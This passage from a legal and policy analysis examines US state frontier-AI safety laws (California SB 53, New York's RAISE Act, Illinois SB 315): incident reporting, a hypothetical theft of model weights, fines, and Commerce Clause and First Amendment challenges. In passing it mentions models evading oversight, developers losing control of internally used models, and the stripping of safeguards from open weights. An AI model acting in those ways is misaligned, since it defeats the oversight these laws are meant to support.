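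Developers can also change their frameworks before disclosing the change. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification. On a literal reading, a company could weaken its testing policy on March 1, release a model on March 2 and explain the change on March 31. The transparency report due at release might reveal the change, but by then people would already be using the model.

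All three statutes preserve duties under other laws, so a developer that followed a reckless framework could still be liable for negligence, but only after someone had been hurt.

These laws are a reasonable way to learn how developers manage risk, but they do little to stop a developer that manages it badly. Some New York legislators seem to want the law to do more. Another Gounardes bill, in committee in May 2026, would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). That would restore part of what Hochul had negotiated away.

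### If someone steals a model

A hypothetical theft of model weights shows how narrow the reporting rules are. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a large developer with offices in San Francisco and New York finds that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. The model can give expert help with biological weapons, and the thieves can remove the safeguards, but nobody has been hurt.

The company does not have to report the theft to California or New York. California counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), which codifies the RAISE Act's terms, uses the same words, as does Illinois. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours because the theft plainly increased the risk of a critical harm. The original RAISE Act would have too, since its text on CounselStack treated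 theft as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk.

The state might still hear about the theft from an employee. California's law would protect a member of the security team who reported it to the attorney general, if the theft showed that the company had broken the security promises in its framework. New York's act does not itself protect that employee.

Suppose that on April 10 someone uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. By noon on April 12, the company has good reason to believe that its model was involved. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the company must report the incident to the new office by noon on April 15.

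California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define that word. If the company discovered the incident on April 12, the report is due on April 27. If its investigators did not confirm the connection until April 20, the company could argue that the deadline is May 5. If the attackers are threatening more hospitals, both states would require the company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

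New York's deadline would give officials useful information almost two weeks earlier, but six weeks would already have passed since the company discovered the theft. If anyone had told the state, it could have used that time to warn hospitals and laboratories or ask federal investigators for help.

The report is short and contains the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Officials must review it and may share it with other parts of government, but neither law gives them a specific power to order the company to do anything. The report is exempt from public-records requests, so the public may learn of the incident only through an annual summary with the names removed.

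If the attack had caused $900 million in damage and no injuries, the company probably would not have had to report it. Requiring companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights would close most of this gap with little added burden, since such thefts should be rare and companies will investigate them anyway. New York's office could arguably add that requirement by regulation.

### The record so far

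Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce a record, and much of that record is confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised incident summaries on January 1, 2027. New York's summaries begin a year later, and Illinois' a year after that. Until the first summary appears, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

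Even if developers reported no incidents, that would be weak evidence that they were avoiding accidents. Thefts and losses of control count only if they hurt someone or cause a catastrophe, so developers could have several serious near misses in a year without reporting any. The attorney general will publish a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, which may reveal more about near misses.

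Published frameworks are also weak evidence that the law had an effect. When California legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. Showing that the law worked would require evidence that the frameworks had become more specific or that companies had followed them more faithfully.

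Enforcement is at an even earlier stage. Nobody can yet have violated the New York or Illinois law, so any penalty before 2027 would have to come under California's SB 53. Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under that law. No state requires an independent assessment of compliance before 2028.

One case provides some evidence of what outside investigations cost. METR, the non-profit whose policy director testified on SB 1047, investigated an attack involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

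An investigator is not fully independent if it relies on the company's voluntary support and on a model closely related to the one it is investigating. But this may have been the only practical arrangement, because few non-profits could spend $400,000 on a single investigation, and a company can refuse access to models it keeps on its own servers. An Illinois auditor will be in a stronger position because the developer must provide the necessary materials and can pay for the work.

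### Can the states do the technical work?

In 2024 Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked whether SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division could hire enough experts. SB 53 avoids much of that problem by giving the state less technical work. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but it does not have to test models, approve frameworks or write technical standards. The act itself appropriated no money for this work.

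New York and Illinois have a better source of funds because they charge the developers. In a hypothetical case where eight companies equally shared the cost of a $4 million office, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. At $200,000 a person, the office could employ 20 people. This suggests that even a well-staffed office would cost each developer little.

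Even with funding, the agencies may lack expertise, because none of the three statutes sets a staffing level or requires them to hire people who understand frontier models. New York chose a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers, and Illinois chose its emergency-management agency. Both have experience with confidential reports and urgent incidents, but they will compete with AI companies for technical staff.

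Eight developers would send an office 32 quarterly summaries of internal use a year, plus any incident reports. A few capable people could read all of that. Checking a summary's accuracy is much harder, because staff would need to examine test results and perhaps run the model themselves. Illinois' auditors could do some of this, but officials would still need to recognise a poor audit.

### Models that never leave the company

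A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and its developer may lose control of it while it writes code or runs experiments. SB 1047 would have applied its pre-release duties to ordinary internal use as well.

The new laws set lighter requirements for internal models. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, usually every three months. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York, the state's office must agree to a different schedule.

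The developer must publish the transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use or modification. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publicly disclosing that it existed. Officials would know only what was in the confidential summaries.

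Some of this secrecy is justified, because thieves could learn from a public notice that a valuable model exists, and a company may train many versions that it never sells. A confidential notice to the state would avoid both problems. In it, the company could report when extensive internal use began, what dangerous capabilities it had found and what safeguards it was using. The current summaries may contain some of this information, but the statutes do not list what the summaries must include.

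### Foreign developers

SB 53 does not say where a developer has to be located, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply to companies outside California. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but a developer in Beijing could meet that test by offering a chatbot to New Yorkers. Even if these laws cover developers outside the state, the Constitution might not let a state regulate them.

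For many foreign developers, size matters more than nationality. A foreign developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a short transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. None of the three laws sets a civil penalty for ignoring these duties, because the penalties apply only to large developers. The penalties don't apply to small American companies either, but those companies are more likely to have employees and investors who expect them to obey the law.

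In theory, New York can fine a large foreign company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file its statement, or $365,000 a year. Collecting the fine would be fairly easy if the company had a US office, bank account or paying customers. A company that only published open weights from abroad might have none of these, and a foreign court might refuse to enforce another government's fine.

New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed. Customers could see from a missing name that a foreign company had not complied. But the lists will not reveal a developer that nobody has heard of. SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to check their customers' identities, which would have helped to find such developers, but the later laws left this requirement out.

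### Copies of open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so a large developer must first summarise the risks it has assessed. This requirement is the law's best chance to influence an open release. Critics can read the summary on the day the weights appear, but by then it may be too late to persuade the company to wait.

The state has much less influence once a model is available to download. Someone who downloads it and spends $500 removing its safeguards is almost certainly not a frontier developer, because they have not used 10^26 operations. These statutes don't require them to write a framework, report an incident or stop sharing the altered copy. Ordinary criminal and civil law would still apply to any harm.

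The original developer must report critical incidents involving "its" models, which probably include unmodified copies. But the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer may not know who is running the model. The public can also report incidents, which is especially useful here because a hospital or security researcher may see an attack long before the developer does.

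SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for people modifying their models. The ten topics in the current frameworks do not explicitly include this. A careful developer should consider it anyway when deciding whether to publish weights, but a less careful one could write a framework that barely discusses it.

### Are the fines large enough?

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for being "large", and 0.01 per cent for one with $10 billion. SB 1047 based its penalties on training costs, so they would have been higher for models that cost more to train. The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer with $500 million in revenue and a model trained with $150 million of computing power.

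| Law | First violation | Share of revenue | Later violation | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | $15 million | 3% | $45 million | 9% |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million | 2% | $30 million | 6% |
| RAISE Act, as amended, and SB 315 | $1 million | 0.2% | $3 million | 0.6% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | $1 million | 0.2% |

For a $1 billion training run, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been a hundred times the maximum under the current law, SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order against the developer, neither of which SB 53 expressly provides for. However, SB 53's smaller fine applies to a wider range of misconduct.

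The $1 million limit applies to each violation, so California could seek up to $10 million from a company that broke ten separate promises in its framework. How to count a single failure that continues over time is less clear. A company that never published a framework might have committed only one violation, no matter how many months had passed.

Developers have reasons to comply beyond avoiding fines. They could lose customers over a public case, and a victim's lawyer could use the violation as evidence of negligence. These consequences should matter to companies that sell to banks, hospitals and governments. They would matter less to a developer in a close race to release a new model. If it expected to earn $5 million a week, less than two days' earnings would cover a $1 million fine for skipping promised tests.

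## May a state regulate AI that is built in another state?

A state can probably set conditions on AI models that companies offer to its residents, even if the companies train them elsewhere. It probably cannot forbid training everywhere. The law is much less certain for models that a company trains in another state and never releases. The main constitutional limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule against state laws that burden trade between states. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2023 in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross.

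### Doing business in California

At a June 18, 2024, hearing on SB 1047, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked opponents what would happen if the bill slowed development. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce worried that companies would develop AI in "states next door that don't have these regulations". Senator Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", according to CalMatters' transcript. He said that whether the bill applied, like California's privacy law, depended on whether a company did business in the state, not on where it built its models.

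On that reading, a company could not have escaped the bill by moving its training from San Francisco to Nevada, only by giving up its Californian customers. If those customers brought in $300 million a year and compliance cost $10 million, giving them up would have cost far more than complying.

Wiener's answer weakened the argument that companies would relocate, but it led to another objection. If the law still applies to a company that moves to Nevada, California is regulating work done in Nevada. Opponents cannot press both objections at full strength, because a company could escape the law by moving only if the law did not apply to work done in other states.

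Doing business in a state is also a looser connection to it than selling a particular model there. Suppose a company sells a chatbot in California and trains a second model in Texas that only its own engineers use. A law on companies that do business in California would cover the second model, but a law on models offered in California would not. SB 1047's first duties would have applied before a company began training a model, and so before it had offered the model to anyone.

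### Three limits on state power

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". Courts have inferred that this clause also limits the states, even when Congress has passed no law. The law firm Arnold & Porter divides the limit into three parts in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network, an industry group.

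The first part prohibits discrimination, meaning that a state may not protect its own businesses by burdening competitors in other states. In 1935 the Supreme Court refused to enforce New York laws that barred milk from other states unless the farmers had been paid New York's minimum price. The laws took away any advantage out-of-state farmers had from lower costs.

The second concerns control of conduct wholly outside the state. In 1989 the Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. The opinion criticised in broad terms state control of commerce beyond the state's borders, and many lawyers read it as a general prohibition on such control.

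The third part is a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced one company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court said a law that treats everyone evenly survives unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", and the word "clearly" favours the state.

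Courts consider delay as well as compliance costs when they measure the burden of a state law on interstate commerce. In an earlier case, the Court refused to enforce an Illinois law that required an unusual type of mudguard on trucks. The mudguards cost $30 or more per truck to fit, and a truck arriving from a state with a different standard might have needed two to four hours of work at the border.

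### The pork case

In November 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12 with about 63 per cent of the vote. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down or turn around in, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the initial cost fell on businesses in other states.

Two farming organisations sued, estimating that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by more than $13 a pig, or 9.2 per cent. The trial court dismissed the case without a trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

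The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. They asked instead for a nearly automatic ("almost per se") rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behaviour in other states, and he read the milk and beer cases as decisions about protectionism.

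Under the *Pike* test, the justices disagreed about whether judges could weigh the producers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests, and whether the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
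| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the lower court |

Six justices kept the balancing test, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. Only four held both views, so the producers lost.

Two industry documents on AI misreport these votes. Arnold & Porter attributes the finding of no substantial burden to the Court, although only four justices joined it. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make the same mistake and also say that the four dissenters would have struck down Proposition 12, when they would only have let the case continue. Both documents therefore make future challenges look harder than they are, even though Perault and Ramaswamy write for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

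An AI safety law could divide the justices differently. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that judges could not compare money with an objection to cruelty. The benefit of preventing a billion-dollar cyberattack is easier to compare with compliance costs, at least in principle. If she accepted that comparison and again found a substantial burden, there could be five votes to weigh the law's burden against its benefits. The state might still win, because the claimed benefits are large and the challenger must show that the burden clearly exceeds them.

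*Ross* also kept the part of the rule on outside conduct that bars states from tying local prices to prices elsewhere. Arnold & Porter reports that in 2025 a federal appeals court went further and struck down Minnesota's limits on what drug makers charged wholesalers outside the state. In *Ross*, Gorsuch also distinguished an Illinois law that had directly regulated share purchases by people with no connection to Illinois, but he left open whether the Commerce Clause or some other part of the Constitution forbids such laws.

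*The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, a Texas Law Review article, finds the remaining rules unclear but warns that strictly limiting states to regulating events inside their borders would be disruptive. It predicts that *Pike* will remain the main limit, partly because several alternatives the justices mentioned have rarely been used in disputes like this one.

### Three hypothetical laws

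Suppose California passes three laws, and a developer with all its offices and computers in Texas challenges each one. The first forbids anyone, anywhere, to train a model using more than 10^27 operations. The second forbids companies to offer a model in California until the model passes specified safety tests. The third requires companies that offer models in California to publish a safety protocol.

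| Law | Discrimination | Control of outside conduct | Burden against local benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training ban | No, if it also binds Californian developers | Probably unconstitutional for a developer with no connection to California | Very heavy burden, which leaving California would not remove |
| Safety condition | No, if laboratories anywhere can do the tests | Probably allowed | Probably allowed for models on the developer's servers, less certain for open weights |
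| Published protocol | No | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The training ban would bind the Texas developer even if it had never dealt with a Californian, much as the Illinois law governed share purchases between people outside Illinois. California could reply that a model trained in Texas might cause a disaster in Los Angeles. This argument is serious because *Ross* repeats an old rule that a state cannot prosecute outsiders for acts elsewhere that neither cause nor aim at harm inside the state. The rule implies that a state can sometimes prosecute outsiders whose acts do cause or aim at such harm. But if a remote possibility of harm were enough, every state could ban almost any dangerous activity in every other state. A court would probably want evidence connecting a particular training run to a danger in California.

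Similarly, Florida's attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court determines that they are safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). Evidence of harm to Floridians would make such an order easier to justify than a general ban. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and halting development there would go much further than stopping its sales in Florida.

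The safety condition closely resembles Proposition 12. The developer could change its model for everyone, make a separate version for California, or stop serving Californians. Four justices thought it was enough that pork producers had equivalent choices. Even Arnold & Porter, writing for industry, concludes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI sold within their borders. It also thinks a *Pike* challenge is unlikely to succeed if a company can block users by location.

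Careless drafting could weaken California's legal position. A law that accepted safety tests only from Californian laboratories would repeat Arizona's mistake of requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. A law might also have trouble if it covered every model "used" in California, including models that reached Californians without the developer's involvement.

That second problem is especially serious for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot keep copies out of California. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that such a developer cannot leave the market, so one state's ban could deprive the whole country of a model. Their example is the original RAISE Act. The final version does not ban release, but the objection would still apply to any state that enacts such a ban.

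A duty to publish a protocol is the easiest of the three to defend. Perault and Ramaswamy object that it makes a company in Seattle or Austin describe decisions made outside the regulating state. Securities laws have similar effects, and Gorsuch listed them among the ordinary laws that a strict territorial rule would threaten. A company can also use one document to satisfy several states. The duty may still raise a First Amendment question, which is separate from the Commerce Clause.

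SB 53 also makes large developers follow the commitments they publish, which affects work in Texas, but they choose most of those commitments. Perault and Ramaswamy's concern about small companies applies less here, since small developers have few duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

States have a weaker case for regulating models that a company uses only internally. Arnold & Porter doubts that doing some business in a state justifies regulating a company's AI work elsewhere if that work has minimal effects in the state. California would have to argue that theft or loss of control of such a model could endanger its residents. Its authority is therefore least certain before a model is released, when a safety rule may do the most good.

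### Can developers train a model for each state?

Kevin Frazier has made the fullest argument against state rules on training. He is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law and also holds positions at the libertarian Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that the development of frontier models was a national matter. His argument has five steps:

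1. A frontier training run takes months and costs too much for a developer to repeat it for fifty states.
2. Training affects the whole model, so a developer cannot train one part for California and another for Texas.
3. A developer that changes its training to satisfy one state will therefore offer the changed model everywhere.
4. People in the other states then have to accept the choices of legislators they did not elect.
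5. The Constitution makes the states equal and ends their authority at their borders, so only the federal government may regulate frontier development.

Training a separate model for each of the fifty states would cost $3.5 billion in computing alone, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. But developers would need separate training runs only if states made incompatible demands. If California required two weeks of testing and New York required four, a developer could satisfy both by testing for four weeks. The requirements would conflict if one state required models to refuse detailed questions about viruses and another prohibited such refusals.

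The second step is true of the main training run. Frazier writes in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that training "is not a modular process". But developers can also change a model's behaviour with fine-tuning, filters and standing instructions, and they can vary some of these by location. A state rule about the data used in the main run would affect everyone, but a rule about what a chatbot tells Californians need not affect people in other states.

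xAI blurred this difference when it challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the company said it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain its Grok model. Among the changes it listed was adding guardrails, which might not require a new training run.

The third step applies only to laws that change how developers train their models. A developer can publish a protocol or report an incident without altering the model. Even a safety test leads to a change only if the developer modifies the model in response to a bad result.

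The fourth step is open to a fair democratic objection, because a person in Ohio cannot vote out a California legislator whose rule delays a useful model. That person can vote for members of Congress, who can override state laws, but Congress may not act for years.

The fifth step is the weakest because the pork producers made a similar argument and lost. Processors cut up each pig and send the parts to buyers in many places, so the producers said farmers would have to raise whole animals to California's standard even when most of the meat went elsewhere. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed, writing that it would be "practically all but impossible" to separate pigs by where their meat would be sold.

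Frazier replies that Proposition 12 did not alter the product or make producers change their whole process. "A pig is a pig," he writes, whereas a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. His distinction has some merit, because a training rule could change the answers a chatbot gives someone in Ohio, while pork from a roomier farm would be much the same meal for that person.

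A developer's better argument would be that it had fewer ways to comply than the pork producers had. The producers said in their complaint that 28 per cent of the industry had already moved to some form of group housing, and some smaller farms welcomed the chance to supply California. A developer that proved it could neither make a separate version nor withdraw from the state would have a stronger *Pike* claim than the producers did, but it would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the local benefit.

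Frazier acknowledges that the legal basis for his fifth step is unsettled. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), a paper for Cato, he doubts that the dormant Commerce Clause is still a reliable way to challenge state laws after *Ross*. He proposes a new doctrine against state laws that close off national markets, divide subjects that need a uniform rule, or obstruct federal efforts.

Frazier's main precedent is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State had refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought there was already enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for him because the state's main purpose was to prevent competition. A law requiring every large developer to test for biological dangers has a different purpose, so *Buck* gives Frazier's argument limited support.

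Others are more confident that state AI laws are vulnerable. *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, a blog post by Farlow, a Vanderbilt law student, argues that many differing state laws could together halt AI development, and that courts would almost certainly find such a burden excessive. But the post relies on the broad language of the beer case without discussing how *Ross* narrowed it, and gives no evidence that existing laws come close to halting development.

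### How one state's rule becomes a national standard

A company facing a new state rule can comply everywhere, make a separate product for that state or stop selling there. For example, if complying everywhere costs $10 million a year and a separate version costs $30 million, a developer that earns $100 million a year in California will comply everywhere. If Wyoming passes the same law and the developer earns $1 million a year there, it will probably stop selling in Wyoming.

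The two laws have identical wording, but only California's becomes a national standard. Kavanaugh thought this made Proposition 12 more objectionable. California buys about 13 per cent of the country's pork, too much for many producers to give up, so he saw the state as imposing its preferences on everyone else. He warned that states might next ban goods from companies that pay workers less than $20 an hour, or ban goods based on whether the company pays for employees' abortions.

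Gorsuch answered that if market size made a law unconstitutional, voters in small states would have more power to regulate local sales than voters in large ones. That would be odd under a Constitution that treats states as equals. This argument also counters part of Frazier's case, which relies on the same principle of equality. But states remain unequal in practice, because Wyoming can pass a law as strict as California's and still have almost no influence over developers.

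Large states have long influenced products sold nationwide. Frazier cites California's emissions rules as an earlier example, though he thinks delaying advanced AI would do more harm. Some rules also spread because other states adopt them. Massachusetts has a pork law much like California's, and New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. Residents of the other states have then at least had their own legislators vote on the rule.

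Defenders of state authority see *Ross* as protecting these democratic choices. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, filed a brief in the case for two law professors and praised the Court for leaving such policy decisions to voters and their representatives. In their paper *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, Schaffner, Hessler and Gambert (2023) welcomed the decision as a victory for farmed pigs. Neither group was writing about AI, but their reasoning supports a state's setting conditions on models offered there. It gives much less support to a ban on training elsewhere.

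Lawmakers' statements can make a state law look more ambitious than it is. A sponsor of the RAISE Act said it would help keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world" safe. Frazier treats this as an admission that New York wants to regulate beyond its borders. But a law that prevents a pandemic protects New Yorkers even if it also protects everyone else. In a *Pike* case, New York would do better to emphasise the benefit to its own residents.

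New York would also need to answer Perault and Ramaswamy's claim that protocols and audits impose costs without making anyone safer. There is still little evidence for or against that claim. However, the pork producers conceded that states may often act on health risks they do not fully understand, so uncertainty about a danger should not by itself be enough to strike down a safety law.

### What courts have decided about AI laws

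xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 law seemed likely to produce a ruling on these questions. The company argued that the law regulated development and deployment entirely outside Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. It objected that a system could fall under the law by affecting a single Colorado resident. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reported that the company also said the law violated the "horizontal separation of powers", the principle that states must respect one another's authority.

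That claim was stronger as applied to companies with no dealings in Colorado than to those selling hiring software to Denver employers. The judge paused enforcement on April 27, 2026, at both sides' request, according to HR Dive, so the order did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order allowed xAI to file a new motion or an amended complaint after the state issued final rules or passed a replacement law. Any new challenge would have to address the narrower law that Colorado passed in May.

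xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4, 2026, a federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case continued, as MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI appealed, but it had challenged the law only on free-speech grounds, so the appeal is unlikely to settle how far a state can regulate AI built elsewhere.

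## Do free-speech rules limit what a state may demand of AI developers?

The First Amendment probably lets a state require a developer to disclose basic facts about an AI product or to report an accident confidentially. A requirement that a developer publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk is harder to defend. Since 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has blocked several similar requirements. No state bans the release of dangerous models, and courts have not settled whether such a ban would restrict speech.

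### How courts test laws that compel speech

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for laws compelling speech:

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the state must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech whose content the state dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
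| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny, but they uphold most disclosure laws under the *Zauderer* standard, which comes from a 1985 case about lawyers who had to disclose fee terms in their advertising. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a court considers the speech commercial and, if so, whether it considers the disclosure factual and uncontroversial.

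Commercial speech is mainly speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, but courts have also treated some product warnings as commercial speech. The "uncontroversial" requirement has become harder to satisfy since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation. But courts later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

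### Reports that California could not compel

A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech and disinformation, and give figures on the posts they had flagged in each. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that the reports only described policies the companies already had.

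The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. Judge Smith, writing for the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), reasoned that the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested political subjects and so were not commercial speech, even though a company with no policy could report that it had none. Smith warned that if every fact that might interest a customer counted as commercial, a state could make companies disclose their managers' political affiliations. California did not argue that the reporting requirement could survive strict scrutiny. In February 2025 the state settled the case and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

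The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result a month earlier in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online services to assess the risks of each new feature that children were likely to use, including the risk of exposure to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company could not write the required assessment without deciding which content was harmful. It also thought the law made companies act as censors for the state.

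California had pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the judges held that the First Amendment still applied. They added that requiring companies to measure and report other types of risk "might not create a problem". They left the block on the reports in place, according to DLA Piper's *The Ninth Circuit's Latest CAADCA Ruling* (2026). According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a second appeal ruling in March 2026 let several of the act's other duties take effect and returned the case to the trial court. That court must still consider age estimation and how much of the act can stand without its invalid parts.

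The closest parallel to the frontier AI laws is a November 9, 2026 ruling on two California climate laws that business groups had challenged. SB 261 would make companies with over $500 million in revenue publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges found that requiring the climate-risk reports probably violates the First Amendment, as does requiring reports on indirect emissions from sources such as suppliers. They let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy.

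A company can calculate its own emissions from fuel and electricity records, but it has to estimate its suppliers' emissions and its future climate risks. The ruling therefore fits the advice Sokhansanj and Arnold gave legislators five months earlier, to require facts rather than judgments. It is preliminary, so the state could still win at trial.

### xAI and the training-data law

AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has fared better in court so far. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while xAI's lawsuit continued. His order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes, treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether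 a model's training data included medical information.

xAI argued that California really wanted to influence what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's outputs. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for instance by showing that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

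xAI also claims that the law exposes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Meanwhile Anthropic and OpenAI have been working to comply, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy group, reports. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to overturn Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

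Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undo AI transparency laws in general. This could happen if the judges decide that information about how a company builds its models is not commercial speech, because many other AI disclosures would then face strict scrutiny. If they decide only that AB 2013 requires too much detail about datasets, SB 53 would be largely unaffected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes the institute's brief supporting California, which argues that giving governments room to require accurate, useful information about commercial products better serves free speech.

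### Are models and their outputs speech?

California has also tried to restrict what people publish with AI. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two new laws on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*, filed on September 17, 2024. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive deepfakes near an election, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them.

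Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 that October because it restricted too much protected speech, including parody. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws, AB 2839 on free-speech grounds and AB 2655 under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services. Kohls did not lose his First Amendment protection by using AI, since he had chosen what to publish.

When a chatbot answers a question, the speaker is harder to identify because nobody chose the words. A developer can argue that it shaped the answers through training and that users have a right to receive information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot.

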